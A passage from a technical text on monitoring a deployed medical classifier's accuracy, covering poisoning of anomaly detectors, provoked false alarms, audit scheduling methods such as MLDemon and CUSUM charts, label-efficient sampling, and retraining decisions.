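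The studies don't directly contradict each other. The second study left out three attacks, two of which used readings more than 20 times outside the normal range. It also applied the false readings to ordinary data from the plant, because the recordings didn't contain the true readings during the attacks. But the reversal shows that an autoencoder's resistance can depend heavily on the details of a test, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its own detector is safe.

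Kravchik and colleagues found three defences that helped. Lowering the alarm threshold forced the opponent to use more poisoned data, and on this dataset the threshold could be cut to a quarter without causing false alarms. Processing longer sequences had a similar effect and reduced the overall detection score by only 2–4%. The most promising defence combined a detector for short sequences with one for long sequences. In a test on artificial signals, the opponent needed eight poisoned samples to defeat the short-sequence detector alone, five to defeat the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 to defeat both together.

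Poisoning also took a lot of data. On the artificial signals, the opponent often needed several times as many poisoned samples as the original training set contained. In a real plant, the process might change before the opponent finished, or an operator might notice the false readings.

### Provoked audits

An opponent can waste the hospital's money by setting off alarms, without fooling the classifier or hiding anything. The batch T² has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if the mean shifts by 0.24 standard deviations. Twelve patients with measurements ten standard deviations from the mean are enough to cause that shift, and so is one patient 120 standard deviations away. A clinic could produce the single extreme value by entering one measurement in the wrong units, and could plausibly call it a mistake.

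If the hospital responds to every alarm with a $14,160 label audit, one provoked alarm a week costs it about $736,000 a year. The harm is greater if its budget is fixed. If it can afford 12 audits a year, ordinary false alarms use up three or four, and an opponent could use up the others in about ten days. The hospital would then have no money to investigate a real loss of accuracy for the rest of the year. Raising the control limit to stop the alarms would also make evasion easier.

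These costs were calculated for an invented hospital, not taken from a documented case of an opponent provoking label audits. Security researchers have long recognised the general threat. Kloft and Laskov mention opponents who send junk data to cause so many false alarms that the operator switches the detector off, but they do not analyse such attacks.

The closest research is on false drift. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) consider opponents who inject false data to make a system adapt to a change that never happened. The opponent may inject isolated false cases or imitate an entire new pattern. False data can also delay the system's response to a real change. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors can't distinguish real drift from adversarial drift.

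One proposed detector relies on reconstruction error, as an autoencoder does. Its training reduces the influence of corrupted cases, and it was reportedly highly robust in experiments with both fully and sparsely labelled data. This training should help most against isolated false cases. If an opponent convincingly imitates a new group of patients, the inputs alone may not show that the group is false.

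A system that retrains automatically after an alarm may learn from the opponent's data, which is worse than wasting money. The hospital avoids this risk if it audits first and retrains only when trustworthy labels confirm a loss of accuracy. It still pays for any audit that the opponent provokes, but that audit protects the classifier.

The hospital can make it harder for an opponent to provoke an alarm by limiting each patient's influence on the batch mean. If it caps each patient's distance at 6.1 standard deviations, the opponent has to alter the inputs of about 20 patients a day instead of one. After an alarm, the hospital can recompute T² without each clinic in turn. If the alarm disappears when one clinic is left out, the hospital can ask that clinic to repeat its measurements before buying any labels. It shouldn't ignore the clinic from then on, since those patients may really have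 changed.

The hospital can also make each audit cheaper by confirming diagnoses one at a time and stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. A standard sequential test with the same false-alarm rate and power as the usual audit needs about 175 labels on average if accuracy hasn't changed. That would cut the cost of a provoked audit roughly in half, to about $7,000.

Capping the number of triggered audits would protect the hospital's budget, but an opponent could trigger audits until the cap was reached and then start altering patients' results. The hospital should therefore reserve part of its budget for audits at random times, which an opponent cannot trigger or predict.

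## How to decide when to audit

An audit policy determines on which days the hospital buys labels and what accuracy it assumes for its classifier between audits. Frequent audits are expensive, but if audits are rare, the hospital may rely on an outdated accuracy figure. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) combines the expense of audits and the error in the assumed accuracy into one formula, and uses it to compare scheduled audits, triggered audits and its own method, which combines labels with a drift signal.

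### Label spending plus error in the estimate

The quantity to minimise is

L = cQ + R

Q is the share of cases that the operator labels. R, the monitoring risk, is the average difference between the estimated accuracy and the true accuracy. The constant c converts the amount of labeling into the same units as the error.

Suppose the hospital would pay $100,000 a year to bring its estimate one percentage point closer to the truth. At that rate, an error of 100 points would cost it the equivalent of $10 million a year. Labelling every patient costs $7.3 million a year, so c is 7.3/10, or 0.73. If the hospital audits 354 patients every 100 days, Q is 354/50,000, or about 0.007. Sampling error makes each audit wrong by about one percentage point on average, so R is about 0.0105 as long as the true accuracy stays the same. L is then about 0.016, which is equivalent to $157,000 a year, a third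 of it for labels.

A hospital that never audited would keep believing its model was 93.5% accurate. Its L would be zero until the accuracy changed. After the new guideline lowered accuracy to 90.1%, L would be 0.034, or $340,000 a year.

Some operators only need to know whether accuracy is above a threshold. For them, R counts an error only if the estimated and true accuracy are on opposite sides of the threshold, and the size of the error is the distance from the true accuracy to the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 92% and the true accuracy is 90%, an estimate of 93% counts as an error of 0.02, but an estimate of 85% doesn't count as an error because it leads to the right decision.

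Neither version includes the harm to patients, which depends on how long a loss of accuracy goes unnoticed.

### Scheduled audits, triggered audits and MLDemon

Under a schedule, the operator labels a batch of cases at fixed intervals and uses the result until the next batch.

The triggered policy comes from *Request-and-Reverify*, which describes two tests in sequence. In one version, the unlabelled test tracks the classifier's uncertainty, measured by the distance between its predicted probabilities and a completely certain prediction. If the average distance rises too far, the operator obtains labels for 2N cases, where N is the number of labelled cases used to train the original classifier. For the labelled test, the operator trains one classifier on the older half of these cases and another on the newer half, then tests each on the half it wasn't trained on. If either does much worse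 than classifiers trained on randomly shuffled halves, the test confirms the drift. If the hospital had trained its classifier on 2,000 patients, each alarm would require 4,000 labels, costing $160,000.

The labelled test can cancel false alarms, but it runs only after the unlabelled test raises an alarm, so the pair misses every change that the unlabelled test misses. The comparison by Ginart and colleagues includes a simpler version, in which each alarm leads to one batch of labels and a new accuracy estimate.

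MLDemon, their own method, works as follows:

1. Label a batch of cases and use the share that the model got right as the accuracy estimate.
2. Measure how far the inputs have moved since the previous batch, and record this drift signal together with the change in measured accuracy.
3. Fit a straight line through all the recorded pairs, so that the drift signal predicts the size of a change in accuracy.
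4. Wait for a fixed number of cases, as under a schedule.
5. Calculate the probability that the estimate is still within a tolerance ε of the true accuracy. If it is at least 1 − ε, wait for one more case and calculate again. Otherwise, label a new batch.

The probability in step 5 combines evidence from the last batch of labels and from the fitted line. The labels become less informative as they age, because accuracy may have changed a little with every new case. The line can make up for this if it has predicted past changes precisely. The operator sets q, a number between 0 and 1, to express how strongly they believe beforehand that such a line exists. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above a threshold, MLDemon also waits longer when the last estimate was far from the threshold.

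MLDemon uses the drift signal only to postpone audits. An alarm never brings one forward, so the waiting time in step 4 is the shortest possible gap between audits. If the signal has been a poor guide to accuracy, MLDemon follows the schedule.

The hospital would probably follow the schedule for years before it had enough audits to fit a useful line. It would run only three or four audits a year, and the recorded changes in accuracy would be mostly noise, because the difference between two audits of 354 patients has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points.

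Ginart and colleagues recommend setting q to 1 − ε, but they prove that the gap between audits is always finite only for lower values of q. They show that at 1 − ε or above, MLDemon may never request another label, and they call this behaviour dangerous. The printed algorithm contains another condition that seems to prevent it, but an operator should still choose a lower q and set a maximum gap. Anyone implementing the method should also check the printed formula for the fitted line's confidence. It gives the probability that the error exceeds the tolerance, whereas the proofs use the same symbol for the probability that it doesn't.

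### Results on three data streams

Ginart and colleagues tested the three policies on streams of spam emails, Australian weather records used to predict rain, and photographs of 400 people whose faces the model had to recognise. The share of people wearing masks in the photographs rose from 10% to 99%, as it might at the start of a pandemic. They measured drift in the photographs by the difference between average embeddings, and in the other two streams by the difference in the model's average confidence. Each audit used 35 labels.

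The researchers counted how many labels each policy needed to reach a target monitoring risk. The strict target was 15% of the way from the risk with every case labelled to the risk with no cases labelled, and the loose target was 30% of the way. The table shows how many labels the scheduled policy needed.

| Stream | Cases | Accuracy at the start | Labels needed, strict target | Labels needed, loose target |
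|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 7,300 | 92% | 7.1% of cases | 6.3% of cases |
| Weather | 45,000 | 86% | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Faces | 40,000 | 38% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In the best cases, MLDemon needed 40% fewer labels than the schedule and about a third fewer than triggered audits. The largest gain was on the face data, where masks clearly changed the embeddings. The triggered policy did well there too, but it missed the gradual drops in accuracy early in the stream and requested labels only near the end, when the number of masks jumped. On the weather data, the signal predicted accuracy too poorly for MLDemon to postpone any audits, so it behaved like the schedule. Triggered audits did about as well as the schedule at the strict target but did badly at the loose one.

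These results support keeping a schedule, but they don't show how much the hospital would save. Even the strict targets allowed the accuracy estimate to be wrong by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, which is too imprecise to detect a fall from 93.5% to 90%. The researchers also tried many settings for each policy and compared the policies at equal risk. An operator can't choose an alarm threshold this way, because calculating the risk requires labels for the whole stream.

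### Worst-case losses under slow drift

No policy can guarantee a good estimate if accuracy can collapse right after every audit. Ginart and colleagues therefore assume that the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes by at most Δ from one case to the next, measured by total variation distance, which means accuracy also changes by at most Δ per case. If the hospital's accuracy fell steadily from 93.5% to 90% over 100 days, or 50,000 cases, Δ would have to be at least 0.035/50,000, or 0.0000007.

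A rough calculation shows how the cost of a schedule depends on Δ. An audit of n labels has an error of about 1/√n, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε² labels. It takes at least ε/Δ cases for accuracy to drift by another ε, so the operator can wait that long before the next audit. The share of cases that it labels is therefore

Q ≈ (1/ε²) / (ε/Δ) = Δ/ε³

and the total cost is

L ≈ ε + cΔ/ε³

The loss is lowest when ε = (3cΔ)^(1/4), which makes both terms proportional to Δ^(1/4). The theorem confirms this worst-case rate for scheduled audits, up to logarithmic factors. It proves the same rate for MLDemon if q is a constant below 1 and ε is proportional to Δ^(1/4), because MLDemon can postpone audits only to a limited extent. Slower drift reduces the loss only modestly, since Δ has to fall to a sixteenth of its value to halve the loss.

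The theorem also shows that no policy has a better worst case. The proof constructs a stream in which a series of coin tosses decides whether accuracy moves above or below a threshold. The drift signal contains no information about the tosses, so under any policy, labels are the only way to tell which way accuracy moved.

For triggered audits, the worst-case loss doesn't shrink with Δ. Suppose the hospital's inputs slowly change until every patient has identical measurements. The detector then compares identical windows and produces the same signal every day. If that signal is above the alarm threshold, the hospital labels every patient from then on and pays c. If it is below the threshold, the hospital never labels anyone again, even if the correct diagnosis for those measurements slowly changes until the classifier is either always right or always wrong. Without new labels, the hospital's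 estimate is the same in both cases, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

A smaller Δ only makes these changes take longer. Once they are complete, the loss continues for the rest of the deployment, which the theorem assumes to be very long. The argument holds for any alarm threshold and any detector that looks back over a limited period. A better detector doesn't help, because the absence of an alarm still can't rule out a loss of accuracy.

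Real triggered audits work slightly better than this extreme construction suggests, because false alarms occasionally cause an audit. Only these accidental audits can reveal a change that does not affect the inputs.

The theorem assumes that labels are correct and immediately available, but a diagnosis at the hospital may take four weeks to confirm. It also covers only gradual change. A guideline that takes effect overnight lowers accuracy by 3.4 percentage points between one patient and the next, so the guarantee for small Δ doesn't apply. A schedule still limits how long the hospital waits for its next audit.

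### When triggering is nearly optimal

Triggered audits can also work almost perfectly. Ginart and colleagues give the example of a model that is always right until a certain moment and always wrong afterwards, with a detector that raises its only alarm at that moment. In that case, one batch of labels is enough.

Less extreme cases include the two-stage chart for overfilled tablets and the hospital's margin density alarm for a rise in borderline patients. Using an alarm to trigger audits suits operators who know which changes are likely to harm their model and that those changes affect the inputs, and who see few harmless changes set off the same alarm.

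MLDemon can also exploit a good signal, though less fully. If the straight-line relationship holds with little noise and accuracy is stable, MLDemon at best needs between about 23% and 47% of the labels that the schedule uses. These limits apply when Δ is very small and the operator wants an estimate of accuracy. The saving can be much larger if the operator only wants to know whether accuracy is above a threshold. For the threshold problem with accuracy that wanders up and down at random, Ginart and colleagues found that the ratio of MLDemon's expected loss to the schedule's shrinks at least as fast as Δ^(1/12), up to logarithmic factors. Δ^(1/12) shrinks very slowly, since a millionfold reduction in Δ lowers it only to about a third of its original value.

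### Waiting for an audit at the hospital

For the $52,000 a year that its 3.65 false alarms cost, the hospital could audit its classifier every 100 days regardless of any alarm.

After the new guideline takes effect, a hospital that relies on alarms waits an average of 100 days for the next false alarm to trigger an audit. The guideline is equally likely to take effect at any point between two scheduled audits, so a hospital that follows the schedule waits 50 days on average and 100 at most. The classifier makes an average of about 850 extra errors before a scheduled audit, half as many as before an audit triggered by an alarm.

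The number of audits is the same, but false alarms come at irregular intervals, and a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. There is a 37% chance of no false alarm in 100 days and a 5% chance of none in 298 days.

An audit also has only about an 80% chance of detecting a loss of this size. Allowing for audits that miss it, the hospital discovers the loss after about 125 days with triggered audits and 75 days with scheduled ones.

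### A few labels every day

The hospital could spread the same labels out and confirm the diagnoses of three or four random patients each day. One day's results say almost nothing, so it needs a control chart that accumulates them. A CUSUM chart compares how likely each result is at 90% accuracy and at 93.5%:

- a wrong classification adds ln(0.10/0.065) = 0.43
- a correct one subtracts ln(0.935/0.90) = 0.038

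The total never goes below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when the total passes about 3.9. If nothing has changed, an alarm occurs about once every 2,000 days. Audits every 100 days with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly report a loss equally often.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) describes several other charts that operators can use on labelled results. DDM compares the current error rate with its lowest so far. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when it differs significantly from the newer part. ECDD uses an EWMA chart, the same kind of running average that the hospital could use with T². Because these charts use labels, they can detect the new guideline.

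The table gives the approximate number of days until the hospital discovers a loss of accuracy. All four policies cost about $52,000 a year when nothing has changed, and all wrongly report a loss about once in 2,000 days.

| Policy | New guideline, accuracy 90.1% | Inputs unchanged, accuracy 70% | More borderline patients, accuracy 90.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after every T² alarm, 1% false-alarm rate | 125 | 100 | 5 |
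| Audit every 100 days | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| T² alarm at 0.5%, plus an audit every 200 days | 99 | 74 | 7 |
| Three or four labels a day with a CUSUM chart | 100 | 11 | 100 |

The daily sample is a little slower than the schedule at finding a small loss of accuracy, because the chart needs about 350 labels from after the change and they accumulate gradually, whereas an audit collects them all at once. The daily sample is much better at catching a large drop, since about 40 labels are enough to reveal an accuracy of 70%.

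Dividing the budget between alarms and scheduled audits adds little delay when the inputs change and avoids the longest delays when they don't. The hospital could also divide it between alarms and daily labels. It would then discover the collapse in about three weeks and the rise in borderline patients in about one, but it would take roughly four months to notice the new guideline. The best combination depends on which losses the hospital fears most. If confirming a diagnosis takes four weeks, every figure in the table rises by 28 days.

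### Unpredictable timing

A fixed audit schedule is a weak defence against a clinic that falsifies its patients' measurements. If the clinic knows when the hospital audits and which days it samples patients from, it can send true measurements on those days and falsify the rest.

The hospital could instead choose one random day in every block of 100. The average wait for an audit rises only from 50 to 58 days. But a clinic that learns of an audit on the tenth day of a block knows that there won't be another in the next 90 days. To prevent this, the hospital can audit each day with an independent 1% chance. Past audits then don't help the clinic predict the next one, but the average wait goes back up to 100 days. This is the same as the average wait for a false alarm, but the clinic can neither provoke these audits nor avoid them by keeping T² low.

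If the hospital audits a random sample of patients every day, there is no day when a clinic can alter measurements without risking detection. The hospital must choose the patients after the clinics have sent their measurements, and the clinics must not learn the choice in time to change anything. If a clinic alters the measurements of 25 healthy patients a day, accuracy falls to 88.5%, and the CUSUM chart detects the drop after about 60 days. The hospital can detect it sooner by sampling more patients from clinics it suspects, as long as it gives those patients less weight when it calculates overall accuracy.

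### Which patients to label

Weighting is also useful when nobody is cheating. The classifier is wrong about 29% of the hospital's borderline patients but only 1.5% of everyone else. A random sample spends most of its labels on patients whose results are almost certain to be right. The hospital can label the two groups separately and combine the results:

overall error rate = 0.18 × borderline error rate + 0.82 × error rate of the rest

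The most precise split gives about 45% of the labels to borderline patients. With that split, about 192 labels estimate accuracy as precisely as 354 random ones, which reduces the cost of an audit from $14,160 to $7,680. If the classifier starts making mistakes on other patients, the estimate stays correct on average because every patient has some chance of selection. But it becomes less precise, because the hospital labels fewer of those patients than it would in a random sample of 354.

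Choosing the best split requires knowing roughly how often the model is wrong in each group. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, propose a method for operators who don't know this. The operator divides the cases into groups and gives each group labels in proportion to its size. Within a group, it is more likely to choose cases about which the model seems unsure. Each result then gets a weight of

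(probability of selection in a simple random sample) / (actual probability of selection)

so that the extra attention to difficult cases doesn't bias the estimate.

They compared this with simple random sampling on six datasets. On MNIST, where the model was wrong about only 1% of the images, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On credit card default data, where the error rate was 19%, the gain was only a factor of 1.4. The advantage is greatest when errors are rare and the model's own uncertainty helps locate them.

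Grouping also protects against misleading uncertainty scores. On a small breast cancer dataset, choosing cases by uncertainty alone was slightly worse than random sampling, with an efficiency of 0.92, while combining uncertainty with grouping reached 1.65. On a set of handwritten digits, though, uncertainty alone did better, with an efficiency of 3.4 compared with 2.2 for the combined method.

Prediction-powered inference uses unlabelled patients as well as labelled ones to estimate accuracy. Suppose a second model predicts the probability that the classifier is right about each patient, and these predictions average 94%. In a random sample of labelled patients, the predictions are two percentage points too high on average. The hospital subtracts this error and estimates that the classifier is 92% accurate. Because the labels correct the second model's bias, the estimate is valid even if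 that model is poor, but a good model makes it more precise.

Active statistical inference adds a rule for choosing whom to label. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate as

θ = average of [f + (Y − f) × ξ/π]

Here f is the prediction for a patient, Y is the true label, π is the probability of labelling that patient, and ξ is 1 if the hospital obtains the label and 0 otherwise. The best π is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error, capped at 1. To estimate those errors, the hospital first needs a fully labelled set of patients.

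Brawand and colleagues extend the method to hospitals with several predictive models, some cheap and some expensive. Their procedure decides which models to run for each patient and which patients to label. In tests on synthetic data and three healthcare tasks, it produced confidence intervals 10% to 40% narrower than active inference with one model at budgets where the choice of model mattered. At other budgets, it matched the better of the simpler methods. Random sampling would need nearly three times as many labels to narrow an interval by 40%.

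All these methods require every case to have a chance of selection. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method without this requirement.

One method links each new input to similar inputs from the previous period, and those to earlier ones, until it reaches cases with known labels. It then uses those labels to estimate current accuracy. The estimate becomes uncertain if the linked cases have conflicting labels. When the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, the operator labels the cases that contribute most to it.

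This method also triggers audits, using the uncertainty of its estimate as the alarm. It assumes that similar inputs in consecutive periods have similar labels, and Koebler and colleagues prove that its error is bounded under this assumption. The new guideline breaks the assumption without raising the uncertainty, so the hospital wouldn't buy any labels.

### After an alarm

When an input alarm goes off, the hospital should check its instruments and, if they are working, audit the classifier. If the audit or a chart of labelled results shows a loss of accuracy, the hospital has to decide how to respond. Most researchers assume that it will retrain the model. Sadeghian and colleagues also consider alerting a person while the old model stays in use, and going back to the old model if a new one performs poorly.

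Their procedure retrains only if a detector has confirmed drift, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If drift is present but one of the other conditions fails, it alerts a person. A new model first handles 20% of cases and then all of them, while the old one keeps predicting in the background for comparison. The procedure restores the old model if the new one is clearly worse, if the new one does worse than always predicting the most common class, or if the inputs appear corrupted. After corruption, it blocks retraining until the inputs have recovered or a time limit runs out. Input monitoring is useful here because it needs no labels and can stop a model from training on data from a faulty sensor.

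In tests on 13 data streams, this procedure didn't always do at least as well as simpler policies, although the researchers had expected it to. When the retraining cost was low, policies that retrained often did best in many cases, but their ranks didn't differ significantly from the procedure's. On four of the streams, within a limited range of higher retraining costs, the procedure beat retraining after every alarm, retraining periodically and doing nothing. It also retrained before any real drift had begun only an eighth to a third as often as the policy of retraining after every alarm. At a low retraining cost, removing the trial period for new models improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams.

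The trial period protects against bad models, but it also delays the replacement when the new model is good. The whole cycle includes three waits for labels. If each wait takes four weeks, the hospital would need at least 12 weeks to replace its classifier. The procedure also assumes that every case eventually gets a label. With the default settings, the training window alone needs 1,890 labels, which would cost the hospital $75,600.

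*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) tests an algorithm that learns when to update a model, using predictions of flight delays. The algorithm used 88% less computing time on updates than a fixed schedule did, and the F1 score, which combines the share of delay predictions that are right with the share of delays caught, rose from 0.17 to 0.21. But about 17.5% of the flights were late, so a model that predicted a delay for every flight would score about 0.30. The results are therefore weak evidence about when to update a model that works.

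A quick adjustment can sometimes replace retraining. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that can recalculate their internal averages from each new batch. This often helps with blurred or noisy images, but it can fail badly when a batch contains mostly one class. In one such test, accuracy fell from 51% to 23%. The paper's method avoided that loss. It labels a few images in each batch, concentrating on those where the adjusted and unadjusted models disagree, and then chooses between the models. On two sets of corrupted images, it was about as accurate as another selection method and used over 90% fewer labels.

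Zhang and colleagues also show how a biased sample can mislead an operator. Suppose a new model is two percentage points better than the old one overall, but the labelled cases come from a group on which the new model is one point worse. As the operator collects more labels from that group, they become more certain that the old model is better. The hospital could make this mistake if it compared two classifiers only on patients who had set off an alarm.
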